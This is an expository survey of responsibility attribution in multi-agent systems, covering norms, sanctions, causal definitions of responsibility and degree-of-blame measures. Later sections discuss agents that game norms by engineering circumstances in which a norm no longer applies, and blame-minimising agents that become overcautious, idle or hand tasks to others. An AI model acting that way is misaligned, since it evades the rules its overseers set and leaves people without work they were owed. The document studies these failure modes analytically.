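# Responsibility attribution in artificial organizations and normative multi-agent systems

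## Agents, norms and organizations

Responsibility attribution is the task of deciding, after an event, which agents are responsible for an outcome. Philosophers and lawyers have long studied this question for people. Computer scientists also study it for systems of several programs that act on their own, pass work to one another and operate under rules they can break. When such a system misses a deadline or damages something, a log may show what each program did, but which of them, if any, are responsible also depends on what "responsible" means, and researchers have defined the word in several ways. They also study responsibility anticipation, in which an agent works out before acting which outcomes its plan could make it responsible for.

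### Agents and multi-agent systems

A software agent is a program that pursues goals in some environment and selects its own actions as it runs. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) lists four properties of agents from the classic literature. An agent is autonomous, which means it works without direct intervention by people or other programs and controls its own actions and internal state. It is reactive, so it responds in good time to changes around it. It is pro-active, so it takes the initiative in pursuing its goals. It also has social ability, which means it can communicate with other agents and sometimes with people. Autonomy in this sense does not imply free will or consciousness, and a program that books flights has it if nobody approves each step.

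The literature also uses mental terms in a technical sense. In the belief-desire-intention model, a standard design for agents, beliefs are the agent's information about the world (which may be wrong), desires are the objectives that motivate it, and intentions are the objectives it has committed to. A designer can inspect these components, so a claim that an agent "knew" something can be checked. The meaning of such a claim is less clear for an agent built on a large language model, a program that generates text from statistical patterns, because the agent's knowledge is implicit in the model's weights.

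A multi-agent system consists of several agents acting in a shared environment. What happens there depends on all of them together, so a designer who understands each agent may still fail to predict how the system will behave. *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2006) describes the resulting problem as making the whole system efficient while respecting each agent's autonomy. Central control is one solution, but it greatly reduces autonomy. Designers can also build social laws into the agents, or coordinate them through the structure of the system, which includes letting them learn norms.

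### Norms and violations

A norm is a rule stating what an agent, a role or a group must, may or must not do or bring about. For example, a programme committee made up of software agents might select papers for a scientific workshop, with a chair that assigns the papers to two reviewers, A and B. One norm might require each reviewer to send its reviews to the chair. Another might require that the authors hear the decision by 1 June.

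The norm for reviewers concerns an action, while the norm about the authors concerns a state of the world and doesn't specify who must do what to bring it about. *Towards an Adaptive and Normative Multi-Agent System Metamodel and Language* (2021) includes this difference among the properties that characterize a norm, along with any rewards and punishments. The difference matters for responsibility. If reviewer B owes the chair a review and sends none, the norm identifies B as the agent that broke it. If the authors have heard nothing by 1 June, several agents may have contributed, and someone has to work out which.

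Formal models usually give norms more parts. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018), for example, uses conditional norms with deadlines and sanctions, which are essentially fines. For the committee, such a norm could require that once submissions close, authors hear the decision by 1 June, with a fine of 100 credits if they don't. This norm sets the fine but doesn't specify who pays it.

A violation is an action or outcome that breaks a norm. Boella and colleagues treat norms as soft constraints, which agents can violate, rather than hard constraints, which a program cannot escape. They cite the computer scientists Meyer and Wieringa, who complained in 1993 that software specifications often ruled out illegal behaviour and so included no instructions for handling it when it occurred. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, addresses this problem by representing what an agent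 ought to do separately from what it does.

A normative multi-agent system is a system of several agents in which explicit norms guide behaviour and the agents can follow or break them. Boella and colleagues also require the system to specify how, and how far, the agents can modify the norms. They object to an earlier definition by Jones and Carmo because it counted the agents as part of the normative system and gave them no control over its norms. The power to break a norm matters more for responsibility than the power to change one, because an agent that can only comply has made no choice to answer for.

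Designers must still decide how to make norms effective. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, frame this as the problem of getting agents to comply with the norms the designer has specified, and they highlight the choice between regimentation and enforcement. Regimentation makes a violation technically impossible. For example, a submission website that stops accepting papers at midnight regiments the deadline for authors. In a model of the system where actions lead from one state to the next, regimentation removes every path that contains a violation. This reduces the agents' autonomy, as *Reasoning about Norms Revision* also notes. Regimentation is also not always practical, since a website can easily refuse a late paper but cannot make an autonomous reviewer write a review.

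Under enforcement, agents can still violate norms, and the system responds to violations, typically with sanctions. The system must therefore monitor agents' behavior, and Boella and colleagues mention police agents in an electronic institution as one way to do this. According to *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026), a norm-capable agent should itself be able to identify the relevant norms, detect compliance and violation, and decide whether to comply in view of the consequences.

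Attribution comes between detection and sanction. Even if a monitor establishes beyond doubt that no author had received a decision by 1 June, the system still has to determine which agent loses the 100 credits. Perfect regimentation would make attribution unnecessary, because there would be no violations.

### What makes a group an organization

An artificial organization arranges agents by roles, tasks and relations between roles, whereas a group of agents under common norms can lack any division of labour. In *A Logic of Agent Organizations*, Dignum and Dignum (2018) borrow from the study of human organizations and distinguish three things a model must represent. The environment is the space in which the organization exists, and the agents do not fully control it. The structure comprises the roles, the relations between them and the organization's objectives. The agents are the entities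 that can act, each with its own capabilities.

A role, such as chair or reviewer, is a position with expectations, obligations and rights that apply to whoever fills it. If another agent replaces reviewer B, the role and its duties remain. Dignum and Dignum separate roles from agents to support open systems, where outside parties build agents that come and go. They also do not assume that an agent shares its organization's objectives. Reviewer B may have joined the committee to earn credits and have no goal concerning the authors. Such an organization has to expect that some agents will not do what their roles require.

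The organization pursues its objectives through plans, which it divides into tasks. The committee's plan has four steps:

1. The chair assigns the papers to the reviewers.
2. Each reviewer reads its papers and sends reviews to the chair.
3. The chair decides which papers to accept.
4. The chair informs the authors.

Each task belongs to a role, and an agent gets the task only because it fills that role. A failure can therefore start before any agent acts. The plan may leave out a necessary task, such as chasing late reviews, or the organization may put an agent in a role beyond its capabilities.

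Relations between roles determine, among other things, who may delegate a task to whom and who monitors whose work. Dignum and Dignum illustrate the importance of these relations with the Dutch gas market. Before liberalization, the state, as monopolist, directed a trader, a shipper and a local transport manager. Liberalization removed the monopolist's role and the hierarchy that had connected the others. The remaining parties could then contract with one another directly, but they typically needed extra capabilities to coordinate without central direction.

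Some recent systems of language-model agents also look like organizations. Bădică and colleagues describe teams whose members adopt roles such as product manager or engineer. Yet *Agentifying Agentic AI* (Dignum and Dignum, 2025) compares these systems with the older research tradition and marks norms, institutions and roles as "not modeled" in them. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a prompt to act as an engineer gives a model a role in the everyday sense but may not contain an explicit obligation whose violation a monitor could detect.

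### Looking back and looking forward

Once agents have roles and tasks, they can be responsible in a forward-looking or a backward-looking sense. Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2023), in *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*, describe forward-looking responsibility as an obligation to bring about or prevent some state of affairs. Backward-looking responsibility means having to answer for an action or state of affairs that has already occurred. When the chair assigns five papers to reviewer B, B has a forward-looking responsibility to review them. If the authors are still waiting on 2 June, B may be responsible for that in the backward-looking sense. B's duty is not enough to establish this, because B may have an excuse for failing in it, or the authors may be waiting because of something another agent did.

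Anticipation takes place before the event, so it is easy to confuse with a duty. Suppose reviewer B, whose duty is to deliver its reviews, considers leaving all its reading to the last day. To anticipate its responsibility, B must ask whether, under this plan, it could later be responsible for the authors not hearing in time. B is predicting a backward-looking judgment, which an agent could do even for an outcome that none of its duties cover.

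De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf*, describe responsibility attribution as *ex post* and anticipation as *ex ante*. Attribution can draw on what the agents did and what resulted, whereas an agent anticipating responsibility knows only its own plan and must consider every way the other agents and the environment might behave. An agent can use attribution to recognize that it has damage to repair, and anticipation to avoid plans that expose it to blame and sanctions. De Giacomo and colleagues hold that any ethical artificial agent should be capable of both.

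### Causal, moral and legal responsibility

Responsibility for past events can also be either causal or moral. Causal responsibility concerns whether an agent's choice caused a certain state of affairs. Moral responsibility, which typically merits praise or blame, requires more. *Responsibility of AI Systems* (Dastani and Yazdanpanah, 2022) sets out three conditions from the philosophers Braham and van Hees. The agent must (1) be autonomous, act intentionally and be able to tell right from wrong, (2) have acted in a way that is causally related to the outcome, and (3) have had a reasonable opportunity to act otherwise. If a car's brakes have failed and it has no room to swerve, the third condition is not met, so on this account it would be unjustified to hold the driving software responsible for the collision.

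Legal responsibility depends on the law in force and can bring liability, such as a duty to pay compensation. De Giacomo and colleagues regard causal responsibility as necessary for both moral and legal responsibility. Dastani and Yazdanpanah, drawing on legal literature, add that a liable agent must have acted knowingly and in line with its preferences. These claims are too simple as general statements about law, since many legal systems make employers pay for some harms that their employees cause, and make producers liable for some defects that they did not know about.

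Most of the formal research defines causal responsibility and then refines it by adding knowledge. Parker and colleagues call responsibility "agentive" when the agent also knew that its actions could or would lead to the outcome. They consider this necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility, which they do not try to formalize, because its criteria are disputed. This restriction is practical because a program can calculate whether reviewer B could have changed the outcome, and whether B knew this, from a model of the available actions and each agent's information. The calculation cannot establish whether B can tell right from wrong. A formal result that B is responsible is a claim about choices, outcomes and perhaps knowledge. It does not settle whether software can deserve blame or whether its owner must pay compensation.

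### The missed deadline

Suppose the chair assigns the papers and reviewer A sends its reviews on time, but reviewer B sends nothing. The chair makes no decision, and 1 June passes without the authors hearing, so the norm is broken.

Reviewer B is the obvious candidate for responsibility, since its reviews are missing. But the norm concerned the authors, and informing them was the chair's task. The chair had also assigned the papers to reviewers, and it may have had time to remind B or find a replacement. Reviewer A did everything the plan required of it, though it could perhaps have taken over B's papers if it had known they were unread. The best answer might be a group, such as the chair and reviewer B together or the whole committee. Candidates outside the committee include the people who designed a plan with no provision for a late review, and whoever built reviewer B. Under a given definition,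 there may also be no individual agent who is responsible.

The story omits several facts that could affect the choice: whether the chair's message reached reviewer B, whether B knew of the deadline for authors, whether the chair could have reached a decision using only A's reviews, and whether anyone was assigned to check progress before 1 June.

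## Why agents should reason about responsibility

An investigator could settle the case of the missed deadline afterwards by reading the logs. Some researchers want the agents themselves to reason about who is responsible, and to do so before anything goes wrong. Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues (2022), in *Reasoning About Responsibility in Autonomous Systems*, argue that agents capable of this could minimise harmful consequences, and that designers should not expect as much from agents that pursue efficiency alone. The case for such agents has three premises:

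1. Autonomous agents can break norms.
2. Whether an outcome breaks a norm often depends on several agents at once.
3. Sanctions and duties of repair fall on the agents that the system holds responsible.

According to this argument, if these premises are true, an agent that wants to comply with norms or avoid sanctions must predict who would be responsible under each of its options.

In the workshop committee, reviewer B could withhold its reviews, and the authors' long wait depended on B, the chair and perhaps A. Parker and colleagues note that multi-agent systems often use backward-looking responsibility to set sanctions or rewards. In *Responsibility for Societies of Agents*, Conte and Paolucci (2004) hold that an agent accountable for a harm has to give reasons for it, repair the consequences and possibly bear some punishment. In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren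 (2026) mention an exception, a contractor who followed every safety regulation and so is not liable for an accident, although a tribunal may still recommend new safety procedures.

It is easier to show that an agent should reason about responsibility if it wants to avoid sanctions than if it only wants to comply. To comply, the chair must ensure that the authors hear by 1 June. If any reviewer can let the chair down, it may have no plan that guarantees this, and it then needs some way to compare its options other than predicting whether the authors will hear in time. For each option, it can ask whether, if the deadline were missed, it would turn out that the chair could have prevented this. Parker and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, agents that all choose plans by a test of this kind can achieve a shared goal without communicating.

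De Giacomo and colleagues give two uses for reasoning about responsibility, repairing damage and avoiding blame, and in both the agent considers others as well as itself. If the chair concludes on 2 June that it should have chased B, it can find a replacement and get the decisions out as soon as possible. An agent can also check in advance whether its strategy, a rule that fixes its action for every situation it may meet, would ever make it responsible. De Giacomo and colleagues point out that if the agent finds no such case, nobody can correctly hold it responsible afterwards, however the others behave. The agent may still be held responsible if its model omits something the others can do, or if the system later applies a different definition of responsibility.

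### Why a list of tasks is not enough

A designer could try to eliminate joint outcomes by splitting the norm about the authors into separate duties. One agent would then be responsible for each violation, and each agent would only have to follow its own list of duties. The committee's plan already assigns its steps this way.

Suppose reviewer B plans to send its reviews at eleven at night on 1 June. The chair then has one hour to decide on all the papers and inform the authors, and may lose the 100 credits if it fails. B would have exposed the chair to a sanction despite completing every task on its own list. Now suppose instead that B sends nothing and the chair waits. The chair hasn't skipped a task either, if its task is to decide once the reviews arrive. A chair that anticipated its responsibility would notice in May that it might later be responsible for the delay because it could have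 prevented it, and it could send a reminder or ask another agent to read B's papers.

The designer can fix these particular lists by giving reviewers an earlier deadline and the chair a duty to send reminders. Royakkers, Grossi and Dignum (2006) explain why such fixes could go on forever. Besides carrying out a plan, a group has to make it, assign agents to its parts and decide what to do if it fails. Somebody must coordinate these activities too, which creates more activities to coordinate, and so on.

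Even with a very long list of tasks, an agent can make the wrong choice when a task conflicts with something more important. In an example from Conte and Paolucci, John has agreed to take out his mother's dog, but he notices some threatening men in front of the house and should stay, because his young sister would otherwise be alone. Conte and Paolucci think John would have to answer for a burglary if he left, but probably not for whatever the dog does because he stayed. He can work out that he should stay only by comparing what he would be responsible for under each option.

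Conte and Paolucci also describe two colleagues, Mary and Ron, who both agree to send a fax for John. Only one of them needs to send it, but John holds both responsible. If Mary would rather stay home that day, she has to call Ron and settle who will send it. Reviewer A and the chair would be in a similar position if both noticed that B's papers were unread. Each might leave the problem to the other, or both might find a replacement. A can better predict what the chair will do if A knows that the chair would be responsible for the delay, and that the chair knows this too.

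The fax example also shows that overlapping duties alone don't make a system safe. Yazdanpanah and colleagues recommend them for resilience, but specify that the agents sharing a duty should be coordinated. If only one agent is responsible for updating a stored value and it fails, no other agent can correct the problem. With two agents responsible, the system is somewhat less efficient but can survive a failure.

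### Making violations impossible

One objection is that perfect regimentation would leave agents no violations to reason about. It requires designers to control the agents or their environment closely enough to prevent every violation. Designers can sometimes do this in a closed system, which one team designs as a whole. The objection holds for cases like a website that refuses late papers, which needs no theory of responsibility.

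Norms about outcomes are harder to regiment, because a violation can result from agents doing nothing, which leaves no action to block. The workshop's website could ensure that every author hears in time by sending them all an automatic rejection just before midnight on 1 June. But the committee would then have rejected papers that nobody had read, and somebody may be held responsible for that instead.

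Designers also have less control in open systems, which Cranefield and Oren describe as systems where autonomous agents must interpret norms and expectations for themselves. Yazdanpanah and colleagues think that different teams with different objectives will probably design and own the agents in future systems, and that one should never expect all the components to behave as intended. The argument for responsibility reasoning therefore applies mainly to open systems and to norms that designers cannot regiment without causing some other harm.

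### Treating a sanction as a cost

Another objection is that, even if violations will happen, an agent can weigh the sanction like any other drawback, without a concept of responsibility. The chair would simply compare the 100-credit sanction with the effort of chasing reviewers.

But the norm doesn't specify who pays the fine, so the chair can't estimate its own cost without a rule that attributes the violation to someone, and different rules yield different costs. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) gives an example of how this can affect an agent's choice. Two self-driving cars approach a junction in snow and crash if neither stops. A car that brakes may skid and fail to stop, with a probability of 0.2 for the first car and 0.6 for the second. If both brake, the probability of a crash is therefore 0.12.

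Mu and Najib divide responsibility using the Shapley value, a method from game theory. Each member of a group gets the average of what it adds when the members join one by one, taken over every possible order. Here, a car's contribution is how much the probability of a crash rises when its actual choice is fixed, while the cars that have not yet joined do their best to avoid a crash. If neither car brakes, the first car's share of responsibility is 0.64 and the second's is 0.24. The first car's share is larger because it was more likely to stop if it tried. The shares add up to 0.88 because a 0.12 probability of a crash would have remained whatever the cars did.

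Suppose the fine for a crash is 100 credits, the second car will not brake, and braking would cost the first car 50 credits in lost time. If the system splits the fine equally, the first car expects to lose 50 credits by driving on and 60 by braking (50 for the delay, plus a 0.2 probability of paying half the fine), so it drives on. If each car instead pays 100 credits multiplied by its degree of responsibility, the first car loses 64 credits by driving on. It loses only 50 by braking, because its degree of responsibility is then zero under Mu and Najib's formula, so it brakes.

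A learning agent could perhaps estimate such costs from the fines it has paid, without representing the rule at all. It would learn slowly where violations are rare, and might have to start again whenever the rule or the other agents changed. Agents trained by reward may also learn to avoid a norm by "defeating" it, which means bringing about circumstances in which it no longer applies. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) addresses this problem. Reviewer B, for example, might create a conflict of interest to escape its reviews. A fine for violations wouldn't deter B, because no violation occurs. The paper's remedy includes a test of responsibility that separates norms the agent defeated from norms that outside causes defeated. Under this test, an agent is responsible if it chose an action that made the defeat more likely than another available action would have.

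An agent can know exactly what it would be responsible for and still choose to violate the norm. Mu and Najib's agents trade off responsibility against expected reward, so a large enough reward can outweigh any share of responsibility. Their framework addresses the claim that agents can calculate the cost without attribution, but not the worry that agents will break norms whenever the reward is large enough. Attribution is still useful after the fine. An agent that treats the sanction as a price may consider the matter closed once it has paid, even though the authors are still waiting for their decisions. An agent that also accepts a duty of repair would then send them.

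### Leaving attribution to a monitor

Since the system needs a monitor to detect violations anyway, the monitor could also attribute responsibility. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) proposes a design like this for large networks of agents, some of which may be selfish or hostile. A tamper-evident ledger records what each agent did, when and with what effect. A rule similar to the Shapley value then divides the blame for an event by checking whether the event would still have occurred if only some of the agents had been able to influence what led up to it. The system intervenes on the agents most responsible for recent events.

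A central monitor may well judge past events better than the agents, because it can have access to more of the record and has no stake in the verdict. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) remarks that people typically blame those upstream to deflect attention from their own part in a failure. A program designed to minimise its own sanctions would have a similar incentive.

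The monitor can take over much of the attribution, but its verdict comes too late for an agent that is still choosing a plan. The chair could submit each plan in advance and ask the monitor for a prediction. But anticipation is hard to centralise unless the agents are willing to share their plans, which their various owners might not allow, and the agents would have to wait for an answer at every decision. It would be simpler for the monitor's operator to publish the attribution rule and let each agent apply it. Even a published rule may not give a definite answer. According to *Legal Responsibilities*, a chain of responsibility among many AI agents may have no unique and logical end, though sufficiently detailed promises about each agent's behaviour can make it possible to locate where something went wrong.

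### Caution, idleness and passing tasks on

Reasoning about responsibility might also make agents behave worse. An agent that minimises its own blame may avoid all risks, do nothing, or hand its tasks to others.

According to Cranefield and Oren, the organization theorists March and Olsen argue that people who know they may have to account for their actions pay more attention to extraneous factors, become more cautious about change and take fewer risks. Cranefield and Oren attribute these effects to human psychology. They concede that designers could build human biases into artificial systems, but they think that rational agents designed to reason about accountability should avoid these effects, though they offer no experiment to support this.

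Their reply is too quick, because caution can also result from incentives. Suppose the chair is considering an unusual paper. If it accepts the paper, it loses credits if the paper proves flawed and gains nothing if the paper proves excellent. If it rejects the paper, nobody finds out what the workshop missed. A perfectly rational chair that cares only about its credits will therefore reject the paper. Designers would have to change the sanctions and rewards, since making the chair more rational would not help. Cranefield and Oren themselves warn that organizations often respond to failures by adding bureaucracy, and that software agents with the power to hold others to account might do the same. They would rather impose new requirements only on the agents that have proved to need them, but they regard how to do this as an open research problem.

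An agent cannot always avoid responsibility by doing nothing. Parker and colleagues consider two cars at a junction, each of which can move or wait. If both move at once, they collide. If both wait throughout, they avoid a collision, but the first car has guaranteed that it will never cross, whatever the other does. Since it could have crossed under a different joint plan, Parker and colleagues hold it responsible for failing to cross. However, if the car has to answer only for collisions, it can avoid all responsibility by never moving.

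Conte and Paolucci hold that agents cannot give up their responsibilities at will. They define an agent as responsible for a harm if it has the power to prevent it. If the chair hands the job of informing the authors to reviewer A, the chair remains responsible as long as it could still step in. However, Conte and Paolucci also say that when several agents are responsible for the same harm, each is accountable only for part of it, and that part shrinks as the number of agents grows. They connect this with the psychologists Latané and Darley's finding that bystanders are less likely to help in an emergency when more people are present. If blame is divided this way, an agent that minimises its own blame would benefit from involving as many others as possible. Holding every agent fully responsible would remove this advantage, but the system might then fine several agents in full for a single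 violation. The objections about caution and about passing tasks on are therefore only partly answered. How serious they are depends on which outcomes agents must answer for and how the system defines responsibility.

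## Causing, allowing and contributing to an outcome

To decide whether an agent is responsible for an outcome, one can compare what happened with what would have happened if somebody had acted differently. The result depends on whose actions one changes. Parker and colleagues define three notions of causal responsibility that differ on this point.

An agent is actively responsible for an outcome if its own actions guaranteed it, meaning that the outcome would have occurred whatever the other agents did. The definition also requires that some other joint plan (a plan with a part for every agent) would have avoided the outcome. This excludes unavoidable events such as the sunrise.

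An agent is passively responsible for an outcome if the outcome occurred and the agent could have prevented it by acting differently while the others acted as they did. When two cars enter a junction at the same moment and collide, each is passively responsible because it could have avoided the collision by waiting. Neither is actively responsible, because the other car could also have avoided the collision by waiting.

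An agent is contributively responsible for an outcome if some coalition needed that agent to guarantee it. A coalition is any group of agents considered as acting together. When the actions of the whole coalition are fixed, the outcome must occur whatever the outsiders do. When only the other members' actions are fixed, some combination of actions by the agent and the outsiders must avoid the outcome.

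Lorini, Longin and Mayor (2014), in *A logical analysis of responsibility attribution*, distinguished active from passive responsibility. They were partly interested in emotions such as guilt and pride, which depend on whom a person considers responsible. Active responsibility corresponds to an operator in stit logic, a family of logics named after the phrase "seeing to it that". In the version that Horty and Belnap published in 1995, an agent sees to an outcome if its choice guarantees the outcome and the outcome was not already inevitable. Passive responsibility corresponds to the idea that an outcome "could have been prevented", which De Giacomo and colleagues describe as a fundamental component of regret.

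Contributive responsibility comes from *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2012), in which Braham and van Hees wanted to allocate responsibility to individuals when many people act together. An action meets their causal condition, the NESS test, if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. The test is only one part of their account of moral responsibility, but Parker and colleagues adapt it as a standalone causal notion.

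### The definitions in symbols

Let N be the set of all agents and ω the outcome. For any coalition J, let G(J) mean that the actual actions of J's members guarantee ω, whatever the agents outside J do. The initial situation is held fixed. G(N) means that ω occurred, because fixing every agent's actions leaves nothing to vary. G(∅), where ∅ is the empty coalition, means that ω was inevitable. Parker and colleagues' definitions can be written in this shorthand as follows.

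| Notion | Whose actions stay fixed | Whose actions vary | Agent i is responsible if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Agent i's | All the other agents' | G({i}) and not G(∅) |
| Passive | All the other agents' | Agent i's | G(N) and not G(N∖{i}) |
| Contributive | Those of a coalition J that includes i, then those of J without i | Everyone else's | G(J) and not G(J∖{i}), for at least one such J |

Parker and colleagues also write the last definition in the notation of stit logic, where STIT_J ω means that J's actions guarantee ω:

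∃J ⊆ N: i ∈ J ∧ STIT_J ω ∧ ¬STIT_{J∖{i}} ω

Active and passive responsibility are special cases of contributive responsibility, in which the coalition is the agent alone or contains everyone, respectively. Each therefore implies contributive responsibility, but an agent can be contributively responsible without being actively or passively responsible.

### Three men push a car off a cliff

Parker and colleagues illustrate this with three men who push a car off a cliff. It takes two men to move the car, but all three push.

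None of the men is actively responsible, because no one man's pushing was enough to cause the fall. If the other two had stopped, the car would have stayed where it was. None is passively responsible either, because no one man's pushing was necessary. If any one man had stopped, the other two would still have pushed the car over.

All three men are contributively responsible. Any two of them together guarantee that the car falls, whatever the third does, but one man alone doesn't. Each man is therefore a necessary member of a pair that guarantees the fall. The coalition of all three would not establish this, since it can lose any one member and still push the car over.

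If only two men had pushed, each would also have been passively responsible. If one man had been strong enough to push the car over alone and nobody could have stopped him, he would have been actively responsible.

### Why someone always contributes to an avoidable outcome

Parker and colleagues prove that contributive responsibility is "complete", meaning that whenever an outcome occurs, either it was inevitable or at least one agent is contributively responsible for it. The proof starts with the coalition of all the agents, whose actions together guarantee the outcome, since it occurred. Removing the agents one at a time eventually leaves the empty coalition, which does not guarantee an avoidable outcome. At some step, therefore, the remaining coalition stops guaranteeing the outcome, and the agent removed at that step is contributively responsible.

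With the three men, removing the first leaves two, who still guarantee the fall. Then removing the second leaves one, who doesn't guarantee it, so this order of removal identifies the second man. Other orders identify the other two.

The proof assumes that the agents' actions determine the outcome. If chance also plays a part, even all the agents' actions together may not guarantee it. Consider again Mu and Najib's example of two cars in the snow. Suppose the first car brakes but skids, which happens with probability 0.2, and the second car doesn't brake, so they crash. The cars' actions did not guarantee the crash, since the first car would probably have stopped. Under the yes-or-no definition that Mu and Najib adapt from the NESS test, neither car is responsible. Their formula based on the Shapley value still gives the second car a degree of responsibility of 0.08, because not braking raised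 the probability of a crash from 0.12 to 0.2.

Completeness may also require more computation. To establish passive responsibility, a program has to find one alternative plan for the agent that would have avoided the outcome. Parker and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-complete, which means that a program can quickly check a proposed alternative but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. For contributive responsibility, a program may also have to search through coalitions. In a system of 30 agents, each agent belongs to about 537 million possible coalitions. Parker and colleagues place this problem in Σ₂ᵖ, a class that computer scientists believe contains harder problems than NP does, but the paper doesn't prove that this problem is one of the harder ones. They outline how existing planning software could check for active and passive responsibility, but leave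 a full implementation to future work.

### Bystanders and second throws

An agent can easily escape active responsibility when other agents could have intervened. Suppose a man single-handedly pushes a light car off a cliff while a passer-by stands close enough to stop him. The man's pushing did not guarantee the fall, because one possible plan for the passer-by would have prevented it. The man is therefore not actively responsible, even if the passer-by was unlikely to help. Similarly, an agent in an organization would not be actively responsible for its failures if it had a capable backup. Active responsibility is a good test of whether an agent had sole control of an outcome, but a system that punished only active responsibility would miss many careless agents.

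A different weakness of contributive responsibility is that it can apply to someone whose action did not bring about the outcome. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) discusses an example from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Both have perfect aim, but Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters the bottle. Billy's rock would have shattered it if she had not thrown. His throw was therefore enough by itself to guarantee that the bottle would shatter, which makes him contributively responsible, and even actively responsible, although his rock never touched it. Neither child is passively responsible, since neither could have saved the bottle by not throwing.

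Chockler and Halpern avoid this result with a causal model, which represents the steps between an action and an outcome as variables linked by equations. Their model includes a variable for whether each rock hits the bottle. Billy's rock did not hit, and their definition of a cause doesn't let one ignore this fact when testing whether his throw caused the shattering. Suzy's throw is therefore a cause and Billy's isn't. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) likewise objects to Braham and van Hees's use of game theory instead of causal models, although it calls their formalization of moral responsibility the most influential one that combines causal and knowledge conditions.

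Arguably, however, Billy should not escape responsibility. Chockler and Halpern think a court would probably hold him partly responsible. Whose rock arrived first makes little difference if the purpose is to discourage agents from throwing rocks, but the causal model gives the better answer when the purpose is to find which component of a system did the damage.

### Degrees of responsibility

Contributive responsibility makes no distinction between a crucial contribution and one among a thousand. Chockler and Halpern define a degree of responsibility for this purpose. An act is decisive if changing it alone would have changed the outcome. If an act is a cause of the outcome, its degree of responsibility is

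1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other facts that one would have to change to make the act decisive. If the act is not a cause, its degree is 0.

Suppose a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. No single vote is decisive. If five of the voters had voted for the opponent, the result would have been 6 to 5, and any one of the remaining six could then have reversed it. Thus k is 5, and each voter has degree 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each of the six who voted for the winner is already decisive, so k is 0 and each has degree 1. The five who voted for the loser have degree 0. In the car example, one of the other two men must stop before a given man's pushing becomes decisive, so each man has degree 1/2.

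The total of these degrees varies from case to case. In the 6 to 5 election it is 6, so a system that fined each agent 100 credits multiplied by its degree would collect 600 credits for one outcome. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. Their definition gives degree 1 to both the only voter in a 1 to 0 election and each winning voter in a 100 to 99 election, though they observe that the latter might reasonably feel less responsible. They mention that Halpern was working on another definition based on the Shapley value to separate these cases. Under the version that Mu and Najib use, the only voter in the first election would have degree 1, each winning voter in the second would have 1/100, and each of the three men would have 1/3.

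The size of an agent's contribution can also matter. In another example from Chockler and Halpern, a porch that can hold at most 999 pounds collapses after one person leaves 900 pounds of garbage on it and a second person adds 100. They give each person a degree of 1/2. Under their own definition, though, each degree should be 1, because removing either load alone would have prevented the collapse. They suggest dividing the weight of an agent's act by that weight plus the weight of the other acts that one would have to change. In this example no other act has to change, so both weighted degrees would still be 1. If the porch could hold only 50 pounds, either load would have been enough to collapse it, and the weighted degrees would be 0.9 and 0.1.

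The result also depends on which alternatives the model allows. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) considers one voter who controls a single vote and another who controls 1,000. If the larger voter can split its votes evenly between the candidates, the smaller voter could have been decisive and has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If these are the only two voters and the larger one must cast all its votes together, the smaller one can never be decisive and its degree is 0. A designer could therefore change an agent's degree by changing what the model allows another agent to do.

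A low degree of responsibility may also be a poor reason to reduce a sanction. Chockler and Halpern cite a standard principle of American tort law, under which a defendant's legal responsibility doesn't decrease just because somebody else also caused the injury. If Suzy and Billy break a $100 bottle at the same instant and Billy has no money, the owner may recover the full $100 from Suzy, although her degree of responsibility is only 1/2.

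The measure is less controversial as a guide to a system's robustness. If a component has degree 1 for some outcome, its failure alone would change that outcome. Chockler and Halpern recommend that designers of fault-tolerant systems keep every component's degree low. For example, if a reviewer on a workshop committee has degree 1 for a successful outcome, the committee would not succeed without that reviewer.

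### Failed team plans

*Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (Alechina, Halpern and Logan, 2017) uses degrees of responsibility to work out which agents caused a team plan to fail. A plan lists the tasks, the agent assigned to each, and the order in which the agents must perform them. A task may have preconditions, which earlier tasks establish and other tasks can undo. For example, surfacing a road makes it impossible to lay cables underneath.

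Alechina and colleagues translate each plan into a causal model. Each task has variables for whether it is possible, whether its agent intends to perform it, and whether the agent performs it. An agent performs a task exactly when the task is possible and the agent intends to do it. The plan succeeds if all the tasks the goal requires are done. When it fails, Alechina and colleagues look for causes only among the agents' intentions, so an agent isn't responsible merely because an earlier failure made its task impossible.

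They use a later version of Halpern's definition of a cause, in which a cause can be a set of facts. If a plan needed two tasks and the agents intended neither, the cause is the two missing intentions together. An agent's degree of responsibility is m/k, where m is the number of facts in the cause that the agent controls. The denominator k is the number of facts in the cause plus the number of other facts that must be held fixed for the test. If several causes are possible, the agent gets the highest value. This version also gives each voter in the 11 to 0 election a responsibility of 1/6, because six votes must change to reverse the result.

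In one of their examples, contractor 2 must prepare a road, contractor 1 must then lay cables, and contractor 2 must finally surface the road. None of this happens. Contractor 2 did neither of its tasks, although both were possible. Contractor 1 could not have laid the cables because nobody had prepared the road, so observers cannot tell whether it would have turned up. If it would have, the cause consists of contractor 2's two missing intentions, and the degrees are 0 for contractor 1 and 1 for contractor 2. If it would not have, the cause consists of three missing intentions, and the degrees are 1/3 for contractor 1 and 2/3 for contractor 2.

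To handle this uncertainty, Alechina and colleagues calculate a degree of blame, which is the average of the possible degrees of responsibility weighted by their probabilities. If there is an even chance that contractor 1 would have turned up, its degree of blame is 1/6. They suggest that one might assume agents intended to do their tasks unless there is evidence otherwise, in which case contractor 1's degree of blame would be 0.

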